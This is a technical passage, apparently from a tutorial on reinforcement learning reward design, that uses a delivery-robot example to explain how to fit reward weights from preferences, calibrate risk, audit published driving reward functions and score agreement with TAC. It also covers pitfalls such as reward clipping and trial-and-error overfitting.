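| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

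The sixth objective adds a penalty for tightening restrictions when infections are low. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.32 on this objective, while direct prompting scored at most 0.14.

The largest gain is on the insulin objective that puts health first. The clearest exception is traffic with safe distances, where the realistic description led EARS to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Three repetitions are too few to settle the smaller differences. The results suggest that a language model may be able to apply a trade-off when choosing between two outcomes and still fail to write a formula for it. Fitting the weights from comparisons requires many more calls to the model.

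EARS also matched or beat two methods that learned from actual simulator runs, given the same number of preferences. But those methods fitted neural networks to raw observations, while EARS used a few well-chosen terms, so the comparison doesn't show that imagined outcomes are as informative as real ones. When the researchers replaced those terms with imagined raw observations, EARS's insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the dialogue used to choose what to measure.

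No human answered a question in any of these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare impossible outcomes, such as a robot delivering ten parcels in zero seconds. A person may also try to explain such an outcome, perhaps by assuming that the customers all live next door, and then answer a different question from the one they were asked.

### Attitudes to risk

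Most of the comparisons in these experiments are between sure outcomes, such as video clips, lap times or imagined totals, so, as in Knox's driving example, they don't measure how much risk the stakeholder would accept.

The insulin task shows how serious this can be. In the version that puts health first, the true reward function subtracts 10 for each unit of insulin and 10 trillion if the patient dies. Suppose the only terms are deaths and total insulin, with at most one unit at each of 5,760 steps. The hardest possible choice is between the patient surviving on 5,760 units and dying on none. Every answer will favour survival, which shows that a death is worse than 5,760 units but not how much worse. A weight that makes a death as bad as 6,000 units fits all the answers. An agent with that weight would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing the patient to save 7 units of insulin, whereas under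 the true reward function the saving would have to be more than a billion units. A TAC score based on single runs wouldn't reveal the error, because both reward functions rank every death below every survival.

A designer can still ask about gambles by setting $x_A$ and $x_B$ to average outcomes. For example, a program could describe the results for 100,000 patients under each of two policies and ask which is better. It could then use the answers in any of the three fitting methods.

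Including gambles would also expose preferences that no fixed weights can express. Suppose an operator wants as many deliveries as possible, but prefers three for certain to an even chance of seven or none. The gamble averages 3.5 deliveries, so with everything else equal, this answer requires a negative weight on deliveries, while the operator's other answers require a positive one. The linear program would find no weights that fit, and the designer would know to look for a missing variable or a nonlinear relationship. A Bradley–Terry or Soft-TAC fit would count this answer as an error and return weights without warning, so it helps to run the linear program on the answers about gambles first.

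## Testing the reward function before training

Fitted weights can still be wrong because the designer may have mistyped a number, left out a variable or relied on a bad answer about which outcome someone prefers. Training an agent would reveal some of these mistakes after hours or days of computing. The designer can find many of them in minutes by calculating the returns of a few runs and checking whether a person would rank the runs in the same order.

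To practice testing, we need a flawed reward function. Suppose a colleague of the robot's designer guessed the weights instead of interviewing the operator. The colleague's reward function gives 80 for a delivery, subtracts 1 for each minute and only 5 for a collision, and adds a bonus of 30 for reaching the halfway point, to get the robot moving.

### Runs that everyone ranks alike

The first check compares the returns of two runs that any reasonable stakeholders would agree on how to rank. A good pair is a run with a disaster and a run in which the agent does nothing. For driving, Knox and colleagues used a run that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. For the robot, we can use a run with a collision after 10 minutes, halfway along a normal route, and a cancelled run.

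| Run | Calculation | Return | Operator's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute delivery | 80 − 20 + 30 | 90 | 1 |
| 40-minute delivery | 80 − 40 + 30 | 70 | 2 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision after 10 minutes | −10 − 5 + 30 | 15 | 4 |

The run with the collision scores 15 and the cancelled run scores 0, so a robot with this reward function would set out even if it were certain to hit someone. This check comes first because it is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's exact weights.

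Deleting the bonus lowers the collision's return to −15 and puts all four runs in the right order. The reward function then passes the first check but is still very bad.

### Risk in familiar units

The second check finds the indifference point of the finished reward function. If $N$ is the number of successful runs that make up for one collision, then

$$N = \frac{G(\text{cancelled}) - G(\text{collision})}{G(\text{delivery}) - G(\text{cancelled})}.$$

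With the guessed weights and no bonus, $N$ is 15/60, or 0.25, so one delivery makes up for four collisions. The robot would set out as long as more than one run in five succeeded. With the weights from the operator's interview, $N$ is 59,940/60, or 999.

Few people can judge such a ratio directly, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. If a full run covers $L$ kilometres and a collision happens halfway, the distance per collision at the indifference point is

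$$(N + 0.5) \times L.$$

With runs of 2 km, the interview weights tolerate one collision in about 2,000 km, and the guessed weights tolerate one in 1.5 km.

The designer can also convert the ratio to the time between collisions. If a robot makes 20 runs a day, 1 collision in 1,000 runs is one every 50 days. For a fleet of ten robots it is one every five days, which may alarm an operator who was comfortable with "1 in 1,000". An operator who would rather close the service than have more than one collision a year across the fleet needs a collision weight of about 4.4 million minutes. We will assume that our operator, whose robots are light and slow, keeps the weight at 59,930 after seeing these figures.

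These figures are the break-even point, beyond which staying in the depot is better. They aren't predictions of how often the robot will collide. If the robot can avoid collisions while losing little reward, for instance by taking a short detour, it will do so and stay well below the break-even point.

### Eight checks and an audit

Knox and colleagues applied these two checks and six others to published reward functions for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They then chose ten and tried to reconstruct each paper's reward function in full, mostly by writing to its designers.

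| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards a way of behaving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | Ranks two runs the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 testable reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | Accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Encourages bad behaviour that trained agents show | One clear case |
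| Missing outcomes | Gives no weight to something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant outcomes | Counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until agents behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose designers explained their process |
| Incomplete description | Omits the time limit, discount factor or similar details | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. (In their preprint, Knox and colleagues had counted missing outcomes among the warnings.)

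The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts don't show how recent reward functions would do. Anyone repeating the audit on reward functions from 2025 or 2026 would need the time limits, step lengths and other details that most of the earlier papers left out.

For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted returns of crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving safely. The tenth belongs to a task where collisions appear to be impossible.

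| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, partly learned by imitation (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
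| City driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

(The first figure in the table corrects a slip. The paper prints −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and so do its later results.)

Only the first two reward functions rank the crash below staying parked. In six of the other seven, the return for crashing halfway is within about 6% of half the return for arriving. The crash penalty is so small that the car loses little more than the reward for the second half of its trip. One of the seven is for a racing game, where nobody expects real-world caution, but the other six were meant for driving on roads.

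### One reward function in detail

At each step, the reward function published with the CARLA simulator computes a weighted sum of the changes in five quantities since the previous step.

| Quantity | Weight on its change |
|---|---|
| Metres covered along the route | 1 |
| Speed in km/h | 0.05 |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 |
| Share of the car that is on the pavement | −2 |
| Share of the car that is in the other lane | −2 |

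Knox and colleagues assume a route of 1 km and a speed of 60 km/h. In the crash, the car swerves completely into the other lane and suffers total damage. The changes telescope, so the returns are

$$\text{crash: } 500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501,$$

$$\text{arrival: } 1{,}000 + 0.05 \times 60 = 1{,}003.$$

A parked car gets 0, so the crash is 501 points better than staying parked, when it should be far worse. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger to make the two equal. Even if the designers intended a different scale for damage, a damage score of 100,000 would subtract only 2 points, which the car earns in 2 metres of progress. The assumed length of the route doesn't matter either, because if the route is $D$ metres long, the crash has a return of about $D/2 + 1$, which is always positive.

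Each successful kilometre is worth about 1,000 points, so the designers would have needed a collision penalty of about a billion points to make the car stay parked unless it could average a million kilometres per collision.

### Comparison with human drivers

The two reward functions that passed the first check fail the second. The table converts their indifference points to distances and driving times.

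| Task | Successful drives per collision | Distance per collision | Driving time per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a crowd | 25 | 1.02 km | 13 minutes |
| Crossing an intersection | 5 | 0.11 km | 22 seconds |

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. The shortest distance was for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying that age group's collision rate by 37, an estimate of how much more dangerous drunk drivers are. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, which is for moving through a crowd, a car could collide 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still count as acceptable.

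This implies the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per collision, about the same as the delivery robot's limit. That limit is reasonable for the robot only because we assumed its collisions are minor.

The comparison is rough because the car in the crowd averaged less than 5 km/h on maps 40 metres across, and police reports leave out small bumps. But the figures differ by a factor of 2,000, so a hundredfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

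The intersection example also shows why a complete description matters. In the reward function from Knox's slides, one collision seemed to cancel out ten crossings. But a car that refuses to cross loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds until time runs out. With a limit of 20 seconds, refusing loses 1 point, and the car should cross if it succeeds just over five times per collision. When buildings or other objects block the view, the limit is 60 seconds and refusing loses 3 points. By the same calculation, fewer than two successes per collision are enough. So the longer time limit, which a designer may think of as a detail of training, makes more risk acceptable at the intersections where the car can see less.

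### Reading the terms

The designer can do most of the remaining checks by going through the reward function term by term. The first is whether each term measures an outcome or rewards behaviour expected to lead to one, which is called shaping. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other cars and steering straight ahead. They considered another two papers arguable and found no shaping in the remaining four.

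Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that they studied closely. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. The paper on the racing agent did note a consequence of shaping, which was that the car didn't take the best line through corners, partly because it "will always try to remain in the track center". Only three of the eight papers reported the return that their agents achieved, so readers of the others can't easily tell whether a car crashed because of its reward function or because it hadn't finished learning.

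Knox and colleagues looked for missing outcomes by comparing each reward function with a list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects outside the car. All ten reward functions lacked at least one. They call the comparison highly subjective, because someone could argue that a penalty for acceleration covers fuel or comfort. Still, a designer who writes such a list before looking at the formula is more likely to notice a missing outcome.

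Designers usually discover loopholes by watching trained agents, but they can also look for them before training by making a good run slightly worse and checking whether its return goes up. We can test the 2020 reward function for the car with a separate motion planner this way. It gives the car 100 points for reaching the goal and also rewards it for keeping its distance from other vehicles, which earns 7.5 points per second on an empty road. It penalises the car for departing from a desired speed, but the agent chooses that speed.

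| Speed on a 1 km route | Time | Distance-keeping reward | Approximate return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 60 s | 450 | 550 |
| 15 km/h | 240 s | 1,800 | 1,894 |

The slower trip has more than three times the return, although nothing about it is better for the passenger. Discounting at 0.99 per second, roughly what the designers used, reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. Knox and colleagues don't mention this loophole, and a trained agent might never find it, but it follows from the formula as they describe it.

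### Scoring many pairs at once

Checking a few pairs by hand shows whether a reward function has an obvious fault. To compare two reward functions that both look reasonable, a designer needs to know how often each one ranks a pair the same way the stakeholder does. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to measure this agreement. It applies *Kendall's tau-b*, a standard statistic from 1945 for comparing two rankings.

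The stakeholder compares pairs of runs or lotteries, and the designer calculates which member of each pair has the higher expected return. Then

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the stakeholder and the reward function order the same way, $Q$ the number they order oppositely, $X$ the number tied only by the reward function, and $Y$ the number tied only by the stakeholder. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement −1. If there are no ties, the formula reduces to the proportion of pairs that agree minus the proportion that disagree. The stakeholder doesn't have to compare every possible pair.

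The colleague's reward function, with its halfway bonus, gives four runs the returns 90, 70, 15 and 0. There are six pairs, and only the collision and the cancelled run are in the wrong order:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{6 \times 6}} \approx 0.67.$$

This reward function makes the worst possible error and still gets a fairly high score of 0.67. Suppose another reward function had a heavy collision penalty but gave the robot half a point for every minute instead of taking one away. It would rank the 40-minute delivery above the 20-minute one and get the other five pairs right, so it would also score 0.67. The second reward function would make the robot waste time, while the first would make it prefer hitting somebody to staying in the depot. TAC counts every pair equally, so the designer should look at the pairs that disagree as well as the score. It also makes sense to reject any reward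 function that fails the first check, whatever its TAC.

The score also depends heavily on which pairs the stakeholder compares. Without the halfway bonus, the colleague's weights rank all four runs correctly and score 1, even though one delivery offsets four collisions. The error shows up when the operator compares cancelling with a gamble that has a 99% chance of a normal delivery and a 1% chance of a collision. The operator prefers cancelling, but the weights rank the gamble higher, with an expected return of 59.25.

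| Prospect | Operator's rank | Return without the bonus | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute delivery | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 40-minute delivery | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| Cancelled | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Gamble with a 1% chance of collision | 4 | 59.25 | 2 |
| Collision | 5 | −15 | 5 |

Two of the ten pairs are now in the wrong order, so TAC falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the weights haven't changed. When all four outcomes were certain, TAC couldn't show how the reward function treats risk.

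### How many runs to rank

Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs that differ in quality, because similar runs may cover only part of the task and can miss faults elsewhere. In their own tests, they chose equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-scoring runs from partly trained agents. A designer who has not yet trained an agent can use recordings of human drivers or operators, or make up outcomes.

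They also tested how well a small sample of runs predicts the result of a large one. They scored 54 reward functions for a small grid game on 1,200 runs and then on smaller samples, using the game's own measure of success in place of a person's preferences.

| Runs in the sample | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
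| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Twelve runs were enough for a rough comparison in this game, but they may not be enough for tasks with rare disasters. If the delivery robot collides once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 12 will almost never contain a collision. The designer should deliberately include collisions, along with gambles at realistic odds.

### Changes that leave the score alone

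TAC depends only on the order of the returns, so Muslimani and colleagues' results about which reward changes preserve a ranking also apply to TAC. In tasks of unlimited length, rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change TAC, and neither does potential-based shaping if both members of each compared pair start from the same distribution of states.

The halfway bonus affected the score because the robot kept it after a collision. If the reward function subtracted the bonus of 30 again whenever a run ended, as potential-based shaping requires, the returns would be 60, 40, 0 and −15, which matches the operator's order.

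In tasks that end, adding a constant to every step can also change TAC. If the colleague adds 1 point per minute to the version with the bonus, the two deliveries both have a return of 110, the collision has 25 and the cancelled run 0. The reward function now ties one pair that the operator doesn't, so $P = 4$, $Q = 1$ and $X = 1$, and TAC drops from 0.67 to

$$\frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{6 \times 5}} \approx 0.55.$$

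### Choosing between reward functions with TAC

Muslimani and colleagues ran a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to test whether the score helps people. In the task, a game called Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

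Participants saw 12 runs in an expert's order of preference, then made choices between two reward functions. Each person made four choices under each of three conditions. The first condition showed only the reward functions, the second added TAC scores, and the third added a plot of how each reward function ranked the runs. A choice counted as successful if agents trained with the chosen reward function did better than agents trained with the other.

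| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time, in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The differences in success and workload are statistically significant, but the differences in time are not. The abstract reports a 1.5-fold reduction in workload and a 41% increase in success, slightly smaller gains than these averages imply. Without TAC, six of the 11 participants chose no better than chance. Nine found the information in a TAC condition most useful, and all 11 said a TAC condition made the decision easiest. Eight liked the version with the plot best. One explained that the plot showed which runs the reward function ranked wrongly, which the score alone can't do.

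The test conditions favoured TAC. The researchers ranked the 12 runs by the number of steps without hunger, without using a human expert, and judged the participants' choices by the same measure. The score given to participants was therefore based on the standard used to judge them. Most of the choices were also between very different reward functions. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one reward function averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while agents trained with the other averaged only one or two. The times exclude the time needed to rank the runs, which a real expert would have to do first.

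### Tuning weights with TAC

In a harder test from their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, to match an expert's preferences. This time the expert was a real person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of the pairs and could change the weights as often as they liked.

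After each change, all eleven people saw the return of both clips in every pair, and six of them also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents with each person's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average share of landings on the pad | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
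| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

People with TAC also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings is statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042, but it is based on very few people. The group without TAC averaged 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is what we would see if one of its five people had found weights that always worked and the other four had failed completely. One or two more successes in that group could have removed the effect.

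The people without TAC had the information they needed to work out how many pairs agreed, so the benefit, if it is real, must come from having a single number to improve. But even with that number, participants made dozens of adjustments, and their agents still did poorly. Agents trained with the game's built-in reward function did much better, landing on the pad every time. So Muslimani and colleagues then developed Soft-TAC, which lets a program do the tuning.

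Both studies gave participants a suitable list of things to reward, so they don't show whether TAC would help someone who has left out an important outcome. It might help if a stakeholder's preferences in some pairs depended on that outcome and no weights on the listed outcomes could reproduce them.

### Measures that need the true reward

Other researchers have proposed ways to compare two reward functions directly. Muslimani and colleagues discuss two, which Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2021 and Blake Wulfe and colleagues in 2022. Both measure the distance between reward functions and ignore differences due to potential-based shaping. But using them to check whether a reward function is right requires comparing it with the true one. The delivery robot's designer doesn't have the true reward function, and if they did, they could use it instead of designing a new one. A 2021 method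 by Daniel Brown and colleagues for verifying whether an agent is aligned also requires a true reward, and it gives only a yes or no instead of a distance.

These measures are useful when a trusted reward function already exists, for example when a designer wants to replace a slow calculation with a faster approximation or check that added shaping hasn't changed the task. TAC can also make this comparison, using the trusted reward function's ranking in place of the stakeholder's. If the designer compares the operator's fitted weights with a new version, the list of prospects should include close decisions, such as the one between the direct route and the detour, because two reward functions can match on every collision and still lead to different routes.

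## Training the agent and revising the reward

An agent can behave badly even if its reward function passed every test before training. The reward function may rank behaviour wrongly, or it may rank behaviour correctly but the agent hasn't learned the behaviour it ranks highest. Longer training may help in the second case but won't correct a wrong reward function, so the designer needs to find the cause before changing anything.

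### Wrong reward or failed learning

The designer can find out whether the reward function or the learning is at fault by comparing the return of the agent's run with that of a run the stakeholder prefers. The preferred run can come from a person steering the robot by remote control or from a simple hand-written program, as long as the agent could have done the same from the same starting point. If the preferred run has the higher return, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the learning is at fault. Otherwise, the reward function is at fault.

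| What the trained robot does | Return | What the operator prefers | Return | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the depot | 0 | 20-minute delivery | 60 | Learning |
| Delivers in 35 minutes by a roundabout route | 45 | 20-minute delivery | 60 | Learning |
| Delivers in 17 minutes across a flower bed | 63 | 20-minute delivery by the path | 60 | Reward function |

Raising the collision weight wouldn't keep the robot off the flower bed, because neither delivery includes a collision. The reward function has no variable for damage to gardens, so the designer has to add one.

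Rare events make the comparison harder. Suppose the robot has learned a route with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. Its expected return is 0, because at that risk the operator couldn't decide between sending the robot and cancelling. But a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no collision, and the average return would then be 60. It is safer to estimate the collision rate from a much longer simulation and calculate the expected return from that.

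Such a comparison can rule out a fault in the reward function only for the runs compared. If the robot never leaves the depot, its runs don't test how the reward function handles flower beds, so a designer who fixes a learning failure should check the reward function again once the robot starts moving.

If the designer has kept shaping in a separate function, as Knox recommends, the plot of true and shaped returns can reveal problems other than bad shaping. If both returns stay flat, the agent isn't learning. If both rise and the operator still dislikes how the agent behaves, the true reward function is wrong.

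Potential-based shaping allows a more exact check. With a potential of 80 minus the minutes still needed, the undiscounted shaped return for a customer 20 minutes away is always 60 less than the true return. If that difference changes during training, the code has a mistake, such as a potential that isn't 0 when the robot cancels.

### Which step to revisit

Once the designer knows that the reward function is at fault, the symptom usually points to one step of the procedure.

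| Symptom | Likely cause | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred run has a higher return than the agent's | Learning failure | The training, leaving the true reward alone |
| The stakeholder objects to something that no variable records | Missing outcome | The choice of variables |
| The per-step terms don't add up to the outcome over a whole run | Non-additive term | The per-step terms |
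| The agent exchanges one outcome for another at a rate the stakeholder always rejects | Wrong weight | The questions about trade-offs and gambles |
| The stakeholder accepts that rate in some runs and rejects it in others | Non-linear preference | The linear form, usually by adding a variable |
| The return in the training log differs from the one calculated by hand | Altered rewards | The settings of the learning program |

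It helps to keep a list of the pairs of runs that exposed faults and to check every later version of the reward function against all of them. Otherwise, a change that corrects the ranking of one pair can reverse another unnoticed. The list also prevents revision by trial and error, because the designer changes the true reward only when it contradicts a ranking the stakeholder has given, not when the agent learns slowly.

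### Rewards that the learning program changes

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because the reward function in the designer's file is still correct. Clipping is an example. With the weights from the interview, the robot loses 1 in an ordinary minute, gains 79 in the minute when it delivers the parcel and loses 59,931 in the minute of a collision. If the learning program clips each reward to between −1 and 1, the robot still loses 1 in an ordinary minute, but it gains only 1 for the delivery and loses only 1 for the collision.

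| Run | True return | Return after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 |
| Collision in minute 10 | −59,940 | −10 |
| 20-minute delivery | 60 | −19 + 1 = −18 |

The delivery now has the lowest return. A robot that learned perfectly from these rewards would stay in the depot. If it had to set out, it would do best to hit something in the first minute, for a return of −1.

Dividing the rewards by 80 before clipping puts all three runs back in the right order, but it leaves the penalty for a collision too small relative to the reward for a delivery. An ordinary minute then has a reward of −0.0125 and a delivery fits inside the range, so a normal run has a return of 0.75. The penalty for a collision is still clipped to −1, so the run that ends in a collision has a return of about −1.11. One collision now cancels out about one and a half deliveries instead of 999, and the robot would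 set out even with a 40% chance of hitting someone. A designer who checked only the order of sure outcomes would miss this.

To keep the true ratios, the designer has to divide the reward by at least 59,931 or turn clipping off. Division shrinks the penalty for a minute to about 0.000017, which may be too small for the algorithm to learn from. Without clipping, the algorithm will occasionally receive a very large penalty, which can make learning unstable. Both are training problems, so the designer can work on them without changing what the operator wants.

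Another way to keep the numbers small is to subtract the average reward from every step, but this can change the ranking of runs. Subtracting any constant from every step can have this effect. A normal delivery averages 3 a minute, so subtracting 3 a minute would make it tie with a cancelled run. The designer can catch all such changes by passing a few test runs through the training program and adding up the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

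### Trial and error among experts

Most designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then tested how this method affects reward functions, using Hungry-Thirsty, a grid game where the agent should avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty.

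A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such functions under several discount factors and learning rates (how far each experience moves the agent's estimates). They ranked the functions by the total number of steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They repeated this with four learning algorithms on 107 functions that experts had written. The last column shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's tau-b, the statistic behind TAC (0 means the rankings are unrelated).

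| Settings compared | Reward functions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithms PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithms PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

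A reward function's success in one setting is almost no guide to how well it will do in another. With one reward function, the agent averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger out of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

These scores count every step of training, so they measure how quickly agents learn as well as what they learn. They therefore don't show that alignment depends on the algorithm. The experiment does show that a designer who judges reward functions by training one agent is partly measuring how well each function suits that agent. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* the reward function.

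They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour on the game. Each person chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain version, which gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The bonus may have encouraged this, because it depended on the agent's performance rather than on stating the task correctly.

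To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward function each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier attempt beat the final choice by at least 20,000 steps under any of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted. Participant P20 had tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. The numbers in the final version were 50 to 150 times larger, which may have disrupted the algorithm's learning, even though rescaling alone never changes the task.

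The criterion is easy to meet, because with about three discarded attempts per person and three algorithms, a final choice had roughly nine chances to lose. The other main result doesn't depend on training runs, because the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward function directly. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the right behaviour, but 53% failed when the two were in opposite corners.

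The interviews suggest that this happened because most participants, again 83%, scored each condition by how desirable it looked. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, gave −1 to being both, and settled on 0.3 for only hungry and −0.35 for only thirsty. Each number looks sensible on its own, but together they reward an agent for staying at the water. Such an agent is hungry and not thirsty about nine steps in ten, so it earns roughly $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.17$ per step.

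By comparison, the walk to food nine steps away earns at most 2.7. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10, and it loses about 9 walking back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and never eat. If the food is only three steps away, eating is the better policy, so a designer who tested only that layout would not notice the problem.

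Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues, who studied a single game, suggest that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. This matches Knox's advice about shaping. The game supports it, since the plain version was correct and learnable.

### Would goals be easier?

If experts find rewards so hard to design, it might be better to let people state a goal without assigning numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared the two approaches with people who were mostly new to AI. Participants watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving taxi, then tried to specify the behaviour they had seen. They specified a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward function by filling in a grid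 of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also highlighted facts that stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often ticked facts that were true only along the way, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, which made the goal impossible to reach. When the videos were clearer, rewards no longer had an advantage. Another 15 people read a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. People still preferred goals, and 87% of participants found them easier to specify. Writing a reward function took about 80% longer than specifying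 a goal.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their test was much easier than the one a reward function faces in this procedure. The tasks involved no chance, and a reward function counted as correct if no available behaviour scored higher than the one in the video, even if others scored the same. A taxi reward function with 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing would have passed. The results suggest that beginners can use additive scores, but participants never had to say how much risk was acceptable. A goal can't express that. "Parcel delivered" gives the robot no reason to avoid collisions, and adding "no collisions" doesn't determine how large a risk of one would justify cancelling the delivery.

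### One reward function for several environments

Most practical projects have the same problem as the reward functions that worked only when food was near the water. A designer adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well in one town, then finds that it behaves badly in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes that the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and let a program infer a common one.

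Suppose the delivery robot works in a crowded square and on a quiet industrial road. A 5-minute detour cuts the chance of a collision by 2 in 10,000 in the square, where the operator wants the robot to take it, but by only 0.5 in 10,000 on the industrial road, where the operator wants the direct route. The designer tries a collision weight of 200,000 in the square and 1,000 on the industrial road, and the robot takes the route the operator wants in both places.

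Neither weight works in both environments, and their average, 100,500, still sends the robot on the pointless detour. The right behaviour in each environment is more informative than the weights because it limits the range of $c$. Taking the first detour is right only if $0.0002c > 5$, so $c$ must be above 25,000, and refusing the second is right only if $0.00005c < 5$, so $c$ must be below 100,000. Any weight between 25,000 and 100,000 works in both environments, including the 59,930 from the interview.

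The program in the 2018 paper makes a softer version of this inference. It assumes that if the true weights are $\theta$, the designer is more likely to write a reward function $\tilde\theta_i$ for environment $i$ when the behaviour it produces there, $\xi_i$, has a high true return:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\,\theta)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ represents how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities over all the environments shows how plausible each candidate set of true weights is. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights.

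Ratner and colleagues tested this with members of the public, who moved sliders to set weights for a grid world (30 people) and a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase (60 people). Setting weights separately for each environment took 51% less time on average than finding one set for all environments at once. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour's return and the best possible return was 70% smaller. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features that mattered. Both methods were easy with two features, and dividing the problem no longer simplified it when each environment contained all five.

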